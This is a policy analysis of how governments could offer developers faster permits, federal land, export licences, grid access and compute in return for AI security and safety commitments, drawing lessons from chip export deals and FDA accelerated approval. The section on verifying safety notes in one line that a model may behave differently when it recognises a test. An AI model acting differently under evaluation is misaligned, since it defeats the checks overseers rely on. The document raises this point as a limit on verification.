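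| 6 | $2 billion | Also the one facing $1.5 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 13 | $4.3 billion | All three | $5.6 billion |

If a government could save developers only three months, it could truthfully announce that a leading developer had accepted its security standard, but the public would gain very little. If it could save them six months, most of the useful change would come from the middle developer, while the best-protected one would get faster access worth $2 billion in return for $100 million of security work.

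Officials could set the standard above what any developer now meets, so that every participant, including companies that are already well protected, would have to improve. But each would also face a higher cost, so the government would need to offer to save them more months, and utilities, manufacturers and county boards control most of the time savings that developers want.

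## Whether governments have the legal power to attach the conditions

A federal agency can demand only what a law authorises. Even if a developer agreed to test its models in return for an earlier opening date, a judge could strike out the term if a rival or a neighbour sued. The government has the most power to set conditions when it offers something it owns, such as land, and the least when it decides whether people may build on their own property.

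### Federal land and computers

The Constitution's Property Clause gives Congress control of land that belongs to the United States, and the Supreme Court has repeatedly described this power as having no limits. Congress has delegated part of this power to the departments. The law that authorises the military's "enhanced use leases" lets a secretary lease out land on terms that the secretary thinks will promote national defence or the public interest. A duty to guard model weights easily meets that standard, and a duty to test models for dangerous abilities probably does too, though no court has considered a testing duty.

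*Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (Doran, Morton and colleagues, 2026) describes Army leases for data centres that can run for 50 years. The Army may inspect the site, and the developer must restore the land when the lease ends. Private landlords usually ask for less. But inspecting a building doesn't show whether anyone tested the models inside it, so a lease with a safety commitment would also need to include a right to see the test records.

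The Energy Department has less freedom to attach conditions. It leases land under the Atomic Energy Act and the law that created the department, and Doran and colleagues say these powers cover property it originally acquired for atomic energy purposes. IFP cautions that the department can acquire more land under the Act only for the Act's own purposes, which are mainly nuclear. The department therefore has a stronger legal basis for leasing out land at Oak Ridge than for buying farmland for a developer. It could also more easily defend a lease term that requires testing models for nuclear weapons knowledge than one that requires testing them for skill at fraud.

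Executive Order 14141 relied on the government's position as a landlord. The same reasoning applies to government compute, since an agency that owns a supercomputer can set terms for its users.

### Export licences

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports for national security and foreign policy reasons, and attach conditions to export licences. Security commitments suit these purposes well, because a stolen or diverted chip defeats the point of the control. Commerce could also justify some safety commitments by arguing that a foreign data centre should not use American chips to train models that help people make weapons.

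Congress exempted most decisions under the Act from the usual law on challenging agencies in court. A company that objected to a condition could still bring a constitutional claim, but few others. The Act forbids Commerce to charge a fee for considering an application, so officials take less legal risk by asking for better security than by asking for money. These powers do not cover developers that install their chips in the United States.

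### Loans, purchases and the Defense Production Act

A government that lends money or buys a service can write its demands into the contract, within the limits of the law that provides the money. Doran and colleagues say that when an agency is a data centre's customer, the contract typically covers cybersecurity certification, incident reporting and the right to audit.

IFP gives examples from infrastructure programmes. Recipients of the 2021 infrastructure law's grants for strengthening the grid were expected to follow recognised cybersecurity standards. Companies that wanted CHIPS Act money had to show how their factories would protect manufacturing processes and research data, which is quite close to protecting model weights. But all of IFP's examples concern security, so they offer little precedent for a lender that wants to decide when a borrower may release a product.

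The Defense Production Act is harder to assess. Title III lets the President lend money and buy goods to expand production for national defence, which the Act defines to include energy production. This authority would support a power plant loan with security commitments attached. Lawyers can disagree about whether the loan would also free the project from environmental review.

Title III allows some of these deals "without regard to the limitations of existing law". IFP thinks the phrase probably waives procedures like NEPA's and might even override local zoning. It concedes that projects under the Act have so far gone through NEPA review, and that federal regulations require this. A narrower reading seems at least as good. In the provision on purchases, the phrase comes just before language about quantities, contract terms and advance payments, so Congress may have meant only to relax the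 rules for government purchases.

IFP also relies on *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), in which the Supreme Court refused to make the Navy publish an environmental study about storing nuclear weapons at a base, because the Navy could not disclose whether it planned to store any there. A company that announces its data centre in a press release would have trouble claiming similar secrecy. BAAJA has made the dispute less important, because courts can no longer halt a project over a flawed NEPA review.

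In a 2023 order, President Biden used a different part of the Act to require developers to report the results of safety tests on their largest models, without offering them any benefit in return. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on whether the Act authorized this requirement.

### Permits and grid connections

Congress creates each kind of environmental permit for a purpose, and an agency can't use the permit for a different purpose, even a good one. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), civil rights groups wanted the Commission to ban job discrimination by the electricity and gas companies it regulated, citing its duty to serve the public interest. The Supreme Court held that "public interest" in the laws governing the Commission meant mainly plentiful energy at reasonable prices. The Commission could stop companies from charging customers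 for the costs of illegal discrimination, but it could not ban the discrimination itself. A regulator that claimed power over AI model testing on the same grounds would probably have an even weaker case.

Grid connections face a further legal obstacle, because the Federal Power Act forbids utilities under FERC's jurisdiction from giving any customer an undue preference. A utility can treat customers differently for a reason that matters to the grid, such as one customer's willingness to cut its consumption when power is short. Congress has also authorised mandatory cybersecurity standards for the grid. IFP's later proposal is consistent with both, because it offers a faster connection to flexible users that secure their grid-facing systems. A faster connection in return for guarding model weights would be much harder to defend, and one in return for testing models harder still, because neither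 changes how the grid works.

An agency might try to get around this by leaving the condition out of the permit and handling cooperative developers' applications first. It would still have to explain to a judge why it had ranked applicants on something unrelated to the statute. It also could not lawfully leave the other applications unprocessed. In a memo on BAAJA as introduced, the lawyer Bookbinder (2026) notes that applicants could enforce the deadlines in court, and that the head of a late agency could not travel more than 25 miles on official business until the work was done.

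### What the Constitution allows in return for permission to build

Congress could solve some of these problems by amending the statutes. The amended statutes would then have to comply with the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Four Supreme Court cases deal with officials who wanted something from a landowner in return for a building permit.

| Case | What happened | What the Court held |
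|---|---|---|
| *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987) | The Nollans could build a bigger beach house only if they let the public walk across their beach. The Commission's main concern was that the house would block the view of the sea from the road. | The condition was unconstitutional, because a path along the beach did nothing for people on the road. A condition needs an "essential nexus" with the harm the permit system is meant to prevent. |
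| *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) | Florence Dolan could enlarge her plumbing store only if she gave the city land for flood control and a cycle path. | The link existed, but the city also had to show that its demand was roughly proportional to the extra flooding and traffic. |
| *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) | Coy Koontz wanted to build on Florida wetlands. The district refused a permit after he declined either to shrink the project or to pay for work on public wetlands elsewhere. | Both tests apply to demands for money, and to permits that officials refuse because the owner won't agree. |
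| *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024) | George Sheetz had to pay a traffic fee of $23,420, set by a county schedule, to put a manufactured home on his land. | Conditions set by legislatures get no exemption from the tests. |

These tests apply to demands for property, including money. An agency could argue that a duty to test models takes no property and only imposes a cost, as any regulation does. That argument would be harder to make if the agency required the developer to pay into a safety fund or hand over a copy of its weights.

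Even then, a court might uphold the bargain if the developer received a real benefit. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court accepted that a pesticide company's trade secrets were property. But when the company made its later submissions, it knew how the government might use and disclose the data, and it submitted them anyway to get its product registered, so the government could hold it to those terms. In *Nollan*, the Court refused to treat permission to build on one's own land as this kind of benefit, but a lease of federal land is much more likely to qualify.

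### Speech outside the programme

The First Amendment also limits the conditions a government can attach. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), Congress had funded groups that fought HIV abroad, on condition that each adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups feared that this would alienate governments and make it harder to work with sex workers. The Supreme Court struck down the condition, holding that Congress could choose what to fund but could not use the funding to control what the groups said outside the programme.

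A lease that required a developer to publicly endorse the government's view of AI risk would probably fail for the same reason. A duty to test models and give the results to an agency looks much more likely to be upheld. A ban on releasing a model that fails the tests is less certain to be upheld, because courts haven't settled when releasing an AI model counts as speech. If it does, a ban covering only models trained on the leased site would be easier to defend as part of the programme than one covering everything the developer makes.

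This is awkward for supporters of the trade, who would want the duties to cover models trained anywhere. The case is less of a threat to a security commitment, because securing the weights doesn't restrict what the developer can say.

### A wetland permit that requires model testing

Suppose a developer wants to fill three acres of wetland for a data centre. The Army Corps of Engineers offers a permit under the Clean Water Act on the condition that the developer tests every model trained there, before release, for its ability to help make a biological weapon.

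Under the Corps' regulations, a permit condition must relate directly to the project's impacts, suit their scale and be reasonably enforceable. Filling the wetland destroys habitat and leaves less room for floodwater, but it doesn't make a model more dangerous, since the developer could train the same model in a building on dry land.

The condition would very likely fail on statutory grounds, before a court considered the Constitution. An official could defend it by citing the Corps' duty to weigh the public interest, since the Corps' list of relevant factors includes "safety" and "the needs and welfare of the people". But after the *NAACP* case, a court would probably read those words in the light of a law about water. Judges have also stopped deferring to agencies on unclear statutes since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Supreme Court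 required clear permission from Congress for agency powers of great economic or political importance.

If Congress amended the Clean Water Act to allow the condition, the developer would challenge it under *Nollan*. The testing duty would probably survive if the court treated it as ordinary regulation, but if the court treated it as a demand for property, it would fail for much the same reason as the beach path in that case. But a Congress willing to pass that amendment could require the same tests from every developer, including those that need no permit under the Act.

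Replacing the tests with a security commitment, such as background checks for staff, wouldn't make the permit lawful. The checks relate more closely to the building than model testing does, but they don't protect the wetland.

### Conditions that arrive after the permit

BAAJA gives agencies a reason to write their conditions early, because Section 1401 restricts changes to a project's existing federal permits. Jaramillo (2026) explains in *When “No Permit Needed” Becomes Permanent* that the original text allowed exceptions for reasons such as fraud, violations of law and urgent new threats. An agency that acted without proving an exception would have to reimburse 25% to 50% of the developer's costs. For a $40 billion campus, that could mean $10 billion to $20 billion if the whole investment counted.

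The Senate then amended the bill. In a second memo, Bookbinder (2026) argues that the new text still effectively protects a permitted project from changes in any federal law. Lawyers at Arnold & Porter disagree. They point to an exemption for action "taken pursuant to any applicable law or regulation", which they think covers new rules that apply to everyone. C2ES Action (2026), a climate group that supported the bill, commissioned their memo and sent it to Congress.

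Even on Bookbinder's reading, a later law on testing models might not conflict with the section, which protects a project's construction and its operation "at normal capacity". A developer that had to hold back one model could use the servers for another. But a new order to rebuild the server rooms to SL5 could shut part of the site for months, so an agency that wants that level of security should ask for it before issuing the permit.

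### What states and localities could do

A state legislature has general power to protect public safety, so California could pass SB 53 without offering developers anything. It can also attach conditions to a benefit. Texas, for example, could limit its sales tax exemption to data centres whose tenants meet a security standard or test their models. *Nollan* would probably not apply, because a tax break isn't permission to build.

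Counties and cities have only the powers their states give them, and zoning law concerns the use of land. A county could probably require a fence and guards, but it couldn't easily require model testing. It might be able to secure testing through a development agreement, a voluntary contract that some states allow. These agreements can include commitments that a locality could not impose on its own.

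Some state conditions would still apply to a project that moved to federal land. The AI Now Institute notes that federal facilities are generally immune from state permits unless Congress waives the immunity, as it has for air pollution. A private tenant may have less protection. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court let California require a permit from a company mining in a national forest, although the Court assumed that the state's land-use plans did not apply there.

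### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides state AI laws in general. The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with AI laws it considered onerous. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an October 2026 explainer, treats a court fight over Colorado's AI law as the test case.

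An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but a federal regulation overrides state law if Congress gave the agency the power to issue it. The privacy group EPIC contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026), which is therefore too strong as a general rule. However, Congress hasn't clearly given any agency the power to issue such regulations for AI models.

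The threat to broadband money is also a kind of trade, with states taking the place of developers. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold some highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol, partly because drunk driving connected highways to the drinking age. Rural broadband and AI regulation are much less closely connected.

Congress could override state laws, which the President can't do. A bipartisan draft in June 2026 proposed a three-year override, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would apply to state laws related to AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Wording like that could cover a testing condition attached to a state tax break, but a county's limits on noise and water would probably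 survive. The three main proposals now before Congress would leave stronger state laws in place.

### Britain

British planning law reaches a similar result without a written constitution. In England, a developer's promise can count in favour of planning permission only if it is necessary to make the development acceptable in planning terms, directly related to the development, and fair in scale. In a 2019 case about a wind turbine in Gloucestershire, the developer had promised 4% of the turbine's turnover to a community fund. The UK Supreme Court held that the council should have ignored the offer because it had nothing to do with the use of the land, and the developer lost its permission. A council would probably have to ignore a promise to test AI models too. Parliament could change this with an ordinary Act that tied faster planning decisions to model testing, and no British court could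 strike the Act down.

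## Chips, grid connections and public computers that already come with conditions

Since 2024, American officials have offered foreign data centres easier access to advanced chips in return for promises about guards, staff, customers and, nominally, model weights. Grid operators have started to offer easier access to power to large users that can cut their consumption, and governments that own supercomputers set terms for the people who use them. Nearly all the promises about AI in these deals concern security.

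### Approving a data centre in advance

In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security offered data centres abroad a way to get controlled chips without a separate licence for each sale. An operator that became a "validated end user" could receive chips under one general authorisation (Federal Register, 2024).

An applicant had to list its current and potential customers, unless the law prohibited this. It also had to describe its physical security, staff access rules, and plans for cybersecurity and incident reporting. Its national government had to assure the US government that the technology would be used safely and securely. Once approved, the operator had to report to the Bureau twice a year and let American officials inspect the site. The Bureau could add other conditions, such as a limit on how much computing power the operator could sell to companies from countries of concern.

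A committee from the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce decides who qualifies. According to CustomsMobile's *End-User Review Committee Procedures*, the members must agree unanimously to approve an operator, so any one department can block approval, but a majority can remove an operator.

*New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (Crosby and López-Casero, 2024) described the programme at its start, before the government had named any approved data centre. The Bureau issued a much larger scheme only three months later, and there is little public record of approvals under the original programme since.

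An older branch of the programme let certain chip factories in China receive American equipment without individual licences. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security removed Intel Semiconductor (Dalian), Samsung China Semiconductor and SK hynix Semiconductor (China) from it, effective 31 December. In its notice, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), the Bureau didn't accuse any of them of breaking a condition. It expected the removals to bring 1,000 more licence applications a year. According to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, Samsung and SK hynix later got licences that they must renew annually.

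A government that can withdraw access this easily has a strong remedy against an operator that breaks its promises. But a change in policy could also end access for an operator that keeps its promises, so operators will give up less to get it. An operator that sees a 20% chance of such a change each year would put its chance of keeping access for the four-year working life of its chips at only 41%.

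### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered chip exports to the whole world. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented the rule as a way to streamline licensing for both large and small orders. Companies in 18 close allies faced few limits, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained almost shut out. Most other countries faced caps on the number of chips they could import.

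A cloud company from the United States or a close ally could avoid most of this by qualifying for "universal" status, which let it build data centres in most of the world without separate licences. In return, an American company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power at home. A company from an allied country could put no more than a quarter of its computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group.

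The Bureau of Industry and Security also wrote the most detailed security commitments any government had attached to AI infrastructure. Data centres had to meet standards consistent with FedRAMP High, which is also on IFP's list. Server rooms could not have windows. Each site needed either guards patrolling at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Operators had to refuse unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the Chinese government or military, and had 30 days to report any chips lost in transit.

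The rules for model weights were more specific still. A company had to store the weights of the most advanced models on machines that no other organisation used. It also had to limit how quickly data could leave through every interface connected to them. If someone could extract the whole model through an interface within six months, the company had to narrow that interface to a well-defined function, such as answering customers' questions. For a model whose weights take up 2 terabytes, the six-month limit works out at:

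2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,800,000 seconds ≈ 127,000 bytes a second

An engineer can measure this rate, and an inspector can check the record. Few other AI commitments are so easy to verify.

Independent assessors would certify each company's compliance every year, and the Bureau could inspect the company's records and buildings. A company that broke the terms could lose its status in one country or everywhere, along with its chip allocation.

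The terms also required operators to make sure that nobody used the chips for human rights abuses such as arbitrary surveillance, which is a limited safety commitment. But operators didn't have to test models for dangerous abilities, and the Bureau specifically left companies free to publish their weights.

Most of the requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025. That month the Trump administration announced it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*). The formal repeal took another 18 months. It also removed the export classification for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

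The law firm says the administration dropped the rule amid protests from industry and from American allies and partners. Many of those governments objected to the caps on their imports. The rule's failure is therefore poor evidence that companies couldn't have met the security terms. But nobody learned what complying would have cost or whether the assessors would have caught violations.

### Chips for the Gulf

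The United States has gone furthest with individual deals in the Gulf. Microsoft (2024) announced a partnership that April with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, backed by a binding agreement that gave assurances to the American and Emirati governments. Both companies promised to follow best practices for the "secure, trusted, and responsible development and deployment of AI". The word "responsible" could cover how models behave, but a promise to follow best practices is open to wide interpretation.

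Concern about chips reaching China delayed the export licence until late that year. The Biden administration then approved it on terms that restricted who could enter the data centre, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* says the administration assumed that foreign governments would accept inconvenient procedures to get superior American technology.

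The Trump administration kept the security terms and also asked for investment. In October 2025 it cleared billions of dollars' worth of chips for the Emirates, but only for American companies such as Oracle, and only after the Emirates had agreed to invest in the United States, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. G42 was still waiting for its licences and promoting its security as a reason to grant them. A Microsoft executive linked that company's licence to its work on cyber and physical security, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025).

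Later in November the government let G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* said both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". G42 says its own compliance framework, approved under the Bureau's guidelines, will govern the chips.

The requirements are mostly secret. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommends that the government publish them, partly so that other buyers would know what to expect. The Bureau published all its standards for the Diffusion Rule, so it could publish a list of duties here too, while withholding the details of a site's defences, which there is a case for keeping secret. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether the conditions are strict or whether anyone has broken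 them.

Approving chips in batches gives the government more power than a building permit would, because a county has to approve a whole building at once. If each chip draws about 2 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the 35,000 approved chips need 70 megawatts. G42's planned campus would have 5 gigawatts, about 70 times as much. The company will need many more licences to fill it, and the Bureau can refuse the next one if G42 breaks its promises.

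### Selling access to China for money

In August 2025 Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain weaker chips sold in China, in return for export licences. Later that month, Nvidia said the government had not yet published a regulation to put the agreement into effect. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chips, and Nvidia's sales of them in the quarter to October were only about $50 million.

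In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China from an expected refusal to case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register capped total shipments of each product to China at half the amount sold to American customers. Buyers had to screen their own users to prevent unauthorised remote access, and every shipment had to be tested in the United States before export. Introl adds that the US government collects a 25% tariff. It can charge this because the chips, mostly made in Taiwan, have to enter the country for testing.

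The payment doesn't make anything safer. If Nvidia sells $1 billion of chips, the government gets $250 million whether the buyer runs a shopping website or designs weapons. The screening and testing requirements do improve security, but only if officials check the buyers. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that the Commerce Department approved H200 sales to a Chinese company whose Beijing office appeared vacant. The company's owners were reportedly linked to a fund on the department's blacklist.

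Chinese buyers can also turn to domestic suppliers. Mills reports that Chinese companies had 41% of China's AI server market in 2025, and that Nvidia's share had fallen from about 95% in 2022 to 55%. By May 2026, Nvidia's forecast for the quarter included no revenue from data centre chips in China. A seller can't get strict conditions or much money from buyers whose government wants them to buy from someone else.

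### The November 2026 rule and the evidence on smuggling

Chinese companies could still use restricted chips by renting them in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed most of this gap on 19 November 2026. Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will rent "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under arms embargoes.

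Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores roughly 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Data centres that already sell such companies more computing power than this have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop. If they do neither, they risk losing access to future chips. The Bureau made an exception for systems that recommend products or videos.

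The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies based in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting duties. This is a modest version of the trade, exchanging quicker access to chips for information about where they go.

The new rule also ended a long period of confusion. After the government stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, some exporters were unsure which older restrictions still applied. The Bureau had to issue guidance in May 2026 confirming that Chinese companies needed licences even for their operations in other countries, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. This record would give a developer reason to worry about a long-term bargain with Washington.

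The evidence on smuggling suggests that written promises have not worked well. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports the research firm SemiAnalysis's estimate that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China. This is 50 times the power of the machines that trained GPT-4. Smuggling is hard to measure, so the true amount could be quite different, but even a tenth of the estimate would be a serious failure.

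The best-known investigation involves Megaspeed, a company that bought large quantities of Nvidia chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says some of the chips may have gone to China. House Democrats have asked for records to find out whether officials mishandled the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

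The government seems to have lost track of a great many chips, even though each is a physical object with a serial number. Officials would probably find it harder to check how a foreign operator's staff handle model weights. The Gulf licences are more promising because each buyer is a well-known company at a known site and expects to need more chips. Hardware that reports its own location could also help.

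### Faster grid connections for flexible users

Electricity grids have to meet demand on the hottest and coldest days of the year, and much of their capacity is idle at other times. A data centre that can cut its consumption for a few hours on those days needs less new grid equipment, so a utility may be able to connect it sooner.

Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American power plants could supply 76 gigawatts of new constant demand if the new users gave up 0.25% of their annual consumption, equal to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. The estimate leaves out limits on transmission lines, so it is too optimistic for places where the lines are already full.

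A developer gives up little. At long-term contract prices, losing 22 hours would cost a 1-gigawatt site about $24 million to $51 million a year. Opening a month earlier would save $333 million in capital costs alone, enough to pay for at least six years of interruptions.

In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to consider federal rules for connecting users above 20 megawatts to the grid. He proposed faster connection studies, possibly within 60 days, for users that agreed to cut their consumption when necessary. In December FERC told PJM to offer new kinds of service to data centres built beside power plants. One lets a customer start sooner if it accepts interruptions until the operator has upgraded the grid. FERC issued its wider orders to regional operators only in June 2026, so most of these offers are too new to have much of a record.

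Texas relies more on compulsion. Under Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, users of 75 megawatts or more that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut them off in an emergency. To discourage speculative applications, the law also requires applicants to pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that they control the site and disclose any similar requests elsewhere in the state. The connection queue was still enormous in April 2026, but it's too early to call the law a failure, since the state's regulator was still writing the detailed rules at the start of that year.

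Other parts of the Texas law come closer to trading access for commitments. The state's grid operator must set up a voluntary service that pays large users to reduce their demand. A data centre that wants to draw power directly from an existing plant needs the regulator's approval, and the regulator can require the data centre to cut its consumption, or give the plant's output back to the grid, when power is short.

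### Why electricity is easier to check than safety

Suppose a grid operator tells a data centre to cut its consumption from 500 megawatts to 300 at 5 p.m. Within minutes, the utility's meter shows whether the data centre complied. Both sides agree on what a megawatt is, and the reading doesn't depend on what the data centre reports. If the data centre ignores the order, the utility can disconnect it. The operator also has a strong reason to check, because it may have to black out other customers if the data centre doesn't comply.

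Engineers can test in advance whether a data center can keep a promise to cut its power use. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, the company Emerald AI slowed less urgent work on 256 Nvidia chips and cut their power use by 25% for three hours. The most important jobs kept running at an acceptable speed, and anyone with a meter could confirm the reduction.

Suppose the same developer has also promised to test each model for its ability to help make a biological weapon. An official can count the tests, but a hundred easy tests may reveal less than one good one. The developer usually chooses which version to test and how hard its staff try to bring out the dangerous ability. The model may also behave differently if it recognises the test. There is no measure of danger that both sides must accept, and if the tests miss a dangerous ability, the official may not find out until someone misuses the model.

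Inspectors can only partly check security. They can count guards, measure how much data leaves a building and see who has access to the weights, but it's much harder to tell whether these defences would stop a skilled spy. So a government that chose conditions because they were easy to check would impose many duties concerning buildings and very few concerning models.

Officials can make a safety commitment easier to check by making part of it a specific, verifiable requirement. A promise to test models responsibly is almost impossible to enforce, so officials could require the developer to give an outside laboratory the final model 30 days before release, and verify this from a dated record. They would still have to trust the laboratory's judgement, but could at least punish the developer for missing the deadline.

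### Public computers

Governments have so far mostly asked the users of their own machines for useful research.

| Programme | Who can use it | What users must do |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource pilot (US) | Researchers and teachers at American institutions, and some small companies with federal grants | Propose a project, keep to it and report the results |
| Genesis Mission (US) | National laboratories and approved outside partners | Pass vetting, meet cybersecurity standards and agree on who owns the results |
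| AI Research Resource (UK) | British researchers and smaller companies | Win approval for a project and report on it |
| AI Factories (EU) | European start-ups, smaller companies and researchers | Apply for a set amount of computing time and file a final report |

The American pilot began in January 2024 and initially favoured research on safe and trustworthy AI. This supports safety research but places no obligations on companies that release models. The agencies that run these programmes check whether each project used its computing time as planned, which is a sensible way to prevent waste.

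The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, has the strictest terms. The Energy Department is combining its supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for AI research, and the order calls for strict security rules for outside users. These rules protect the government's data and computers, but not the model weights a company keeps elsewhere.

Frontier developers have little need for any of this computing power. A start-up can get up to 50,000 chip-hours through the "fast lane" of the EU's AI Factories, enough to run 23 chips for three months. Training GPT-4 reportedly took about a thousand times as many chip-hours, on older chips. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that donate resources to the American pilot.

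Larger machines might appeal to them more, but probably not enough. At 2 kilowatts a chip, the Energy Department's planned 100,000-chip machine would draw about 200 megawatts. OpenAI's planned campus in Ohio is about 40 times that size. The EU also wants "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each, partly funded by private investors. These could matter a lot to a European developer that can't afford its own, so they may be a better place to attach safety commitments.

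The American government has other things that frontier developers want. In December 2025 the Energy Department signed agreements on the Genesis Mission with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies can supply their models to the laboratories and work with scientists whose data they couldn't easily get elsewhere. Access to that data, or to the department's nuclear weapons experts, would probably be worth more to a large developer than time on a supercomputer.

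### Growth zones, European permits and Chinese power subsidies

Other governments also help with infrastructure, usually to get more of it built on their own territory. In 2025 Britain began choosing "AI Growth Zones", which get help with planning and grid connections. The government looks for sites that can get at least 500 megawatts by 2030 and bring jobs and investment to the area. In November 2025 it added electricity discounts that start in April 2027 and are worth up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland. At the full discount, a 500-megawatt site there running at 80% of capacity would save about £84 million a year.

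The main requirements for a zone concern power, land and local benefits, and none obliges a developer to test its models. The government put cybersecurity duties for large data centres in a separate bill, which covers sites inside and outside the zones. But ministers choose the zones and pay for the discounts, so they could ask developers for more. An annual discount would also be easier to withdraw than planning permission.

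The European Commission outlined a similar idea in April 2025 for its Cloud and AI Development Act. It wanted to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, partly by simplifying permits for projects that met requirements on resource efficiency and innovation. The Commission has less reason than Washington to put safety commitments in a permit, because an inspector can check a building's water and electricity use and the EU already regulates the most capable models through its AI Act.

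China's offer comes with the clearest condition. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. Data centres with Nvidia chips didn't qualify. Technology companies had complained that Chinese chips needed 30% to 50% more electricity for the same work. At half price, a data centre that used 50% more electricity would still pay 25% less than one running Nvidia chips at full price.

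The subsidy protects China's chip supply rather than its models, and it has nothing to do with safety. But it rewards companies for doing something that costs them money and that they would often rather not do, and an inspector can check whether they did it by looking at the servers.

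## What drug, environmental and workplace programmes show about speed in return for promises

Most of the deals over chips and electricity are too new or too secret for anyone to check whether companies kept their promises. Older programmes offer more evidence. For decades American regulators have given drug companies, factories and other employers faster approval or lighter supervision in return for promises, and auditors and academics have examined some of the results.

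### Drugs that go on sale before the final trial

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally lets a company sell a drug only after trials show that it helps patients, for instance by keeping them alive longer. Since 1992 the FDA has also offered "accelerated approval" for some drugs that treat serious diseases. The company can start selling once trials show an effect, such as tumour shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. In return, it must run a confirmatory trial to test whether the drug provides that benefit. The company and the FDA agree on a completion date, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails.

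A data centre lease could work similarly, letting a site open early and requiring stronger protection later. In both cases the company gets something valuable at the start and then has to do work it might prefer to put off.

In September 2022, the US health department's Office of Inspector General reported in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* that the FDA had granted 278 accelerated approvals by the end of 2021. For 104 of them, the confirmatory trials were still incomplete in May 2022, and 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its original due date. Four were more than five years late, including one that was nearly 12 years late.

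The 35 overdue cases are a third of the incomplete ones but only 13% of all the approvals. However, the count leaves out trials that companies finished late. Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome studied approvals from 2012 to 2021 and found that about half of the confirmatory studies were late, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists. They also wrote that drug manufacturers "face few consequences for delays", HCPLive reports.

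Companies sometimes have good reasons for being late. Medical Economics mentions changes in who owns the drug and improvements in standard treatment, which can make a trial's design out of date. A data centre operator could face similar problems if it sold the building or if hackers found a way around its planned defences.

But delay can also be profitable. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the 18 drugs with overdue trials. Some of those drugs may work, so the spending wasn't necessarily wasteful. Still, a company can earn as much with its trial three years behind schedule as with it on time, and a failed trial could end its sales.

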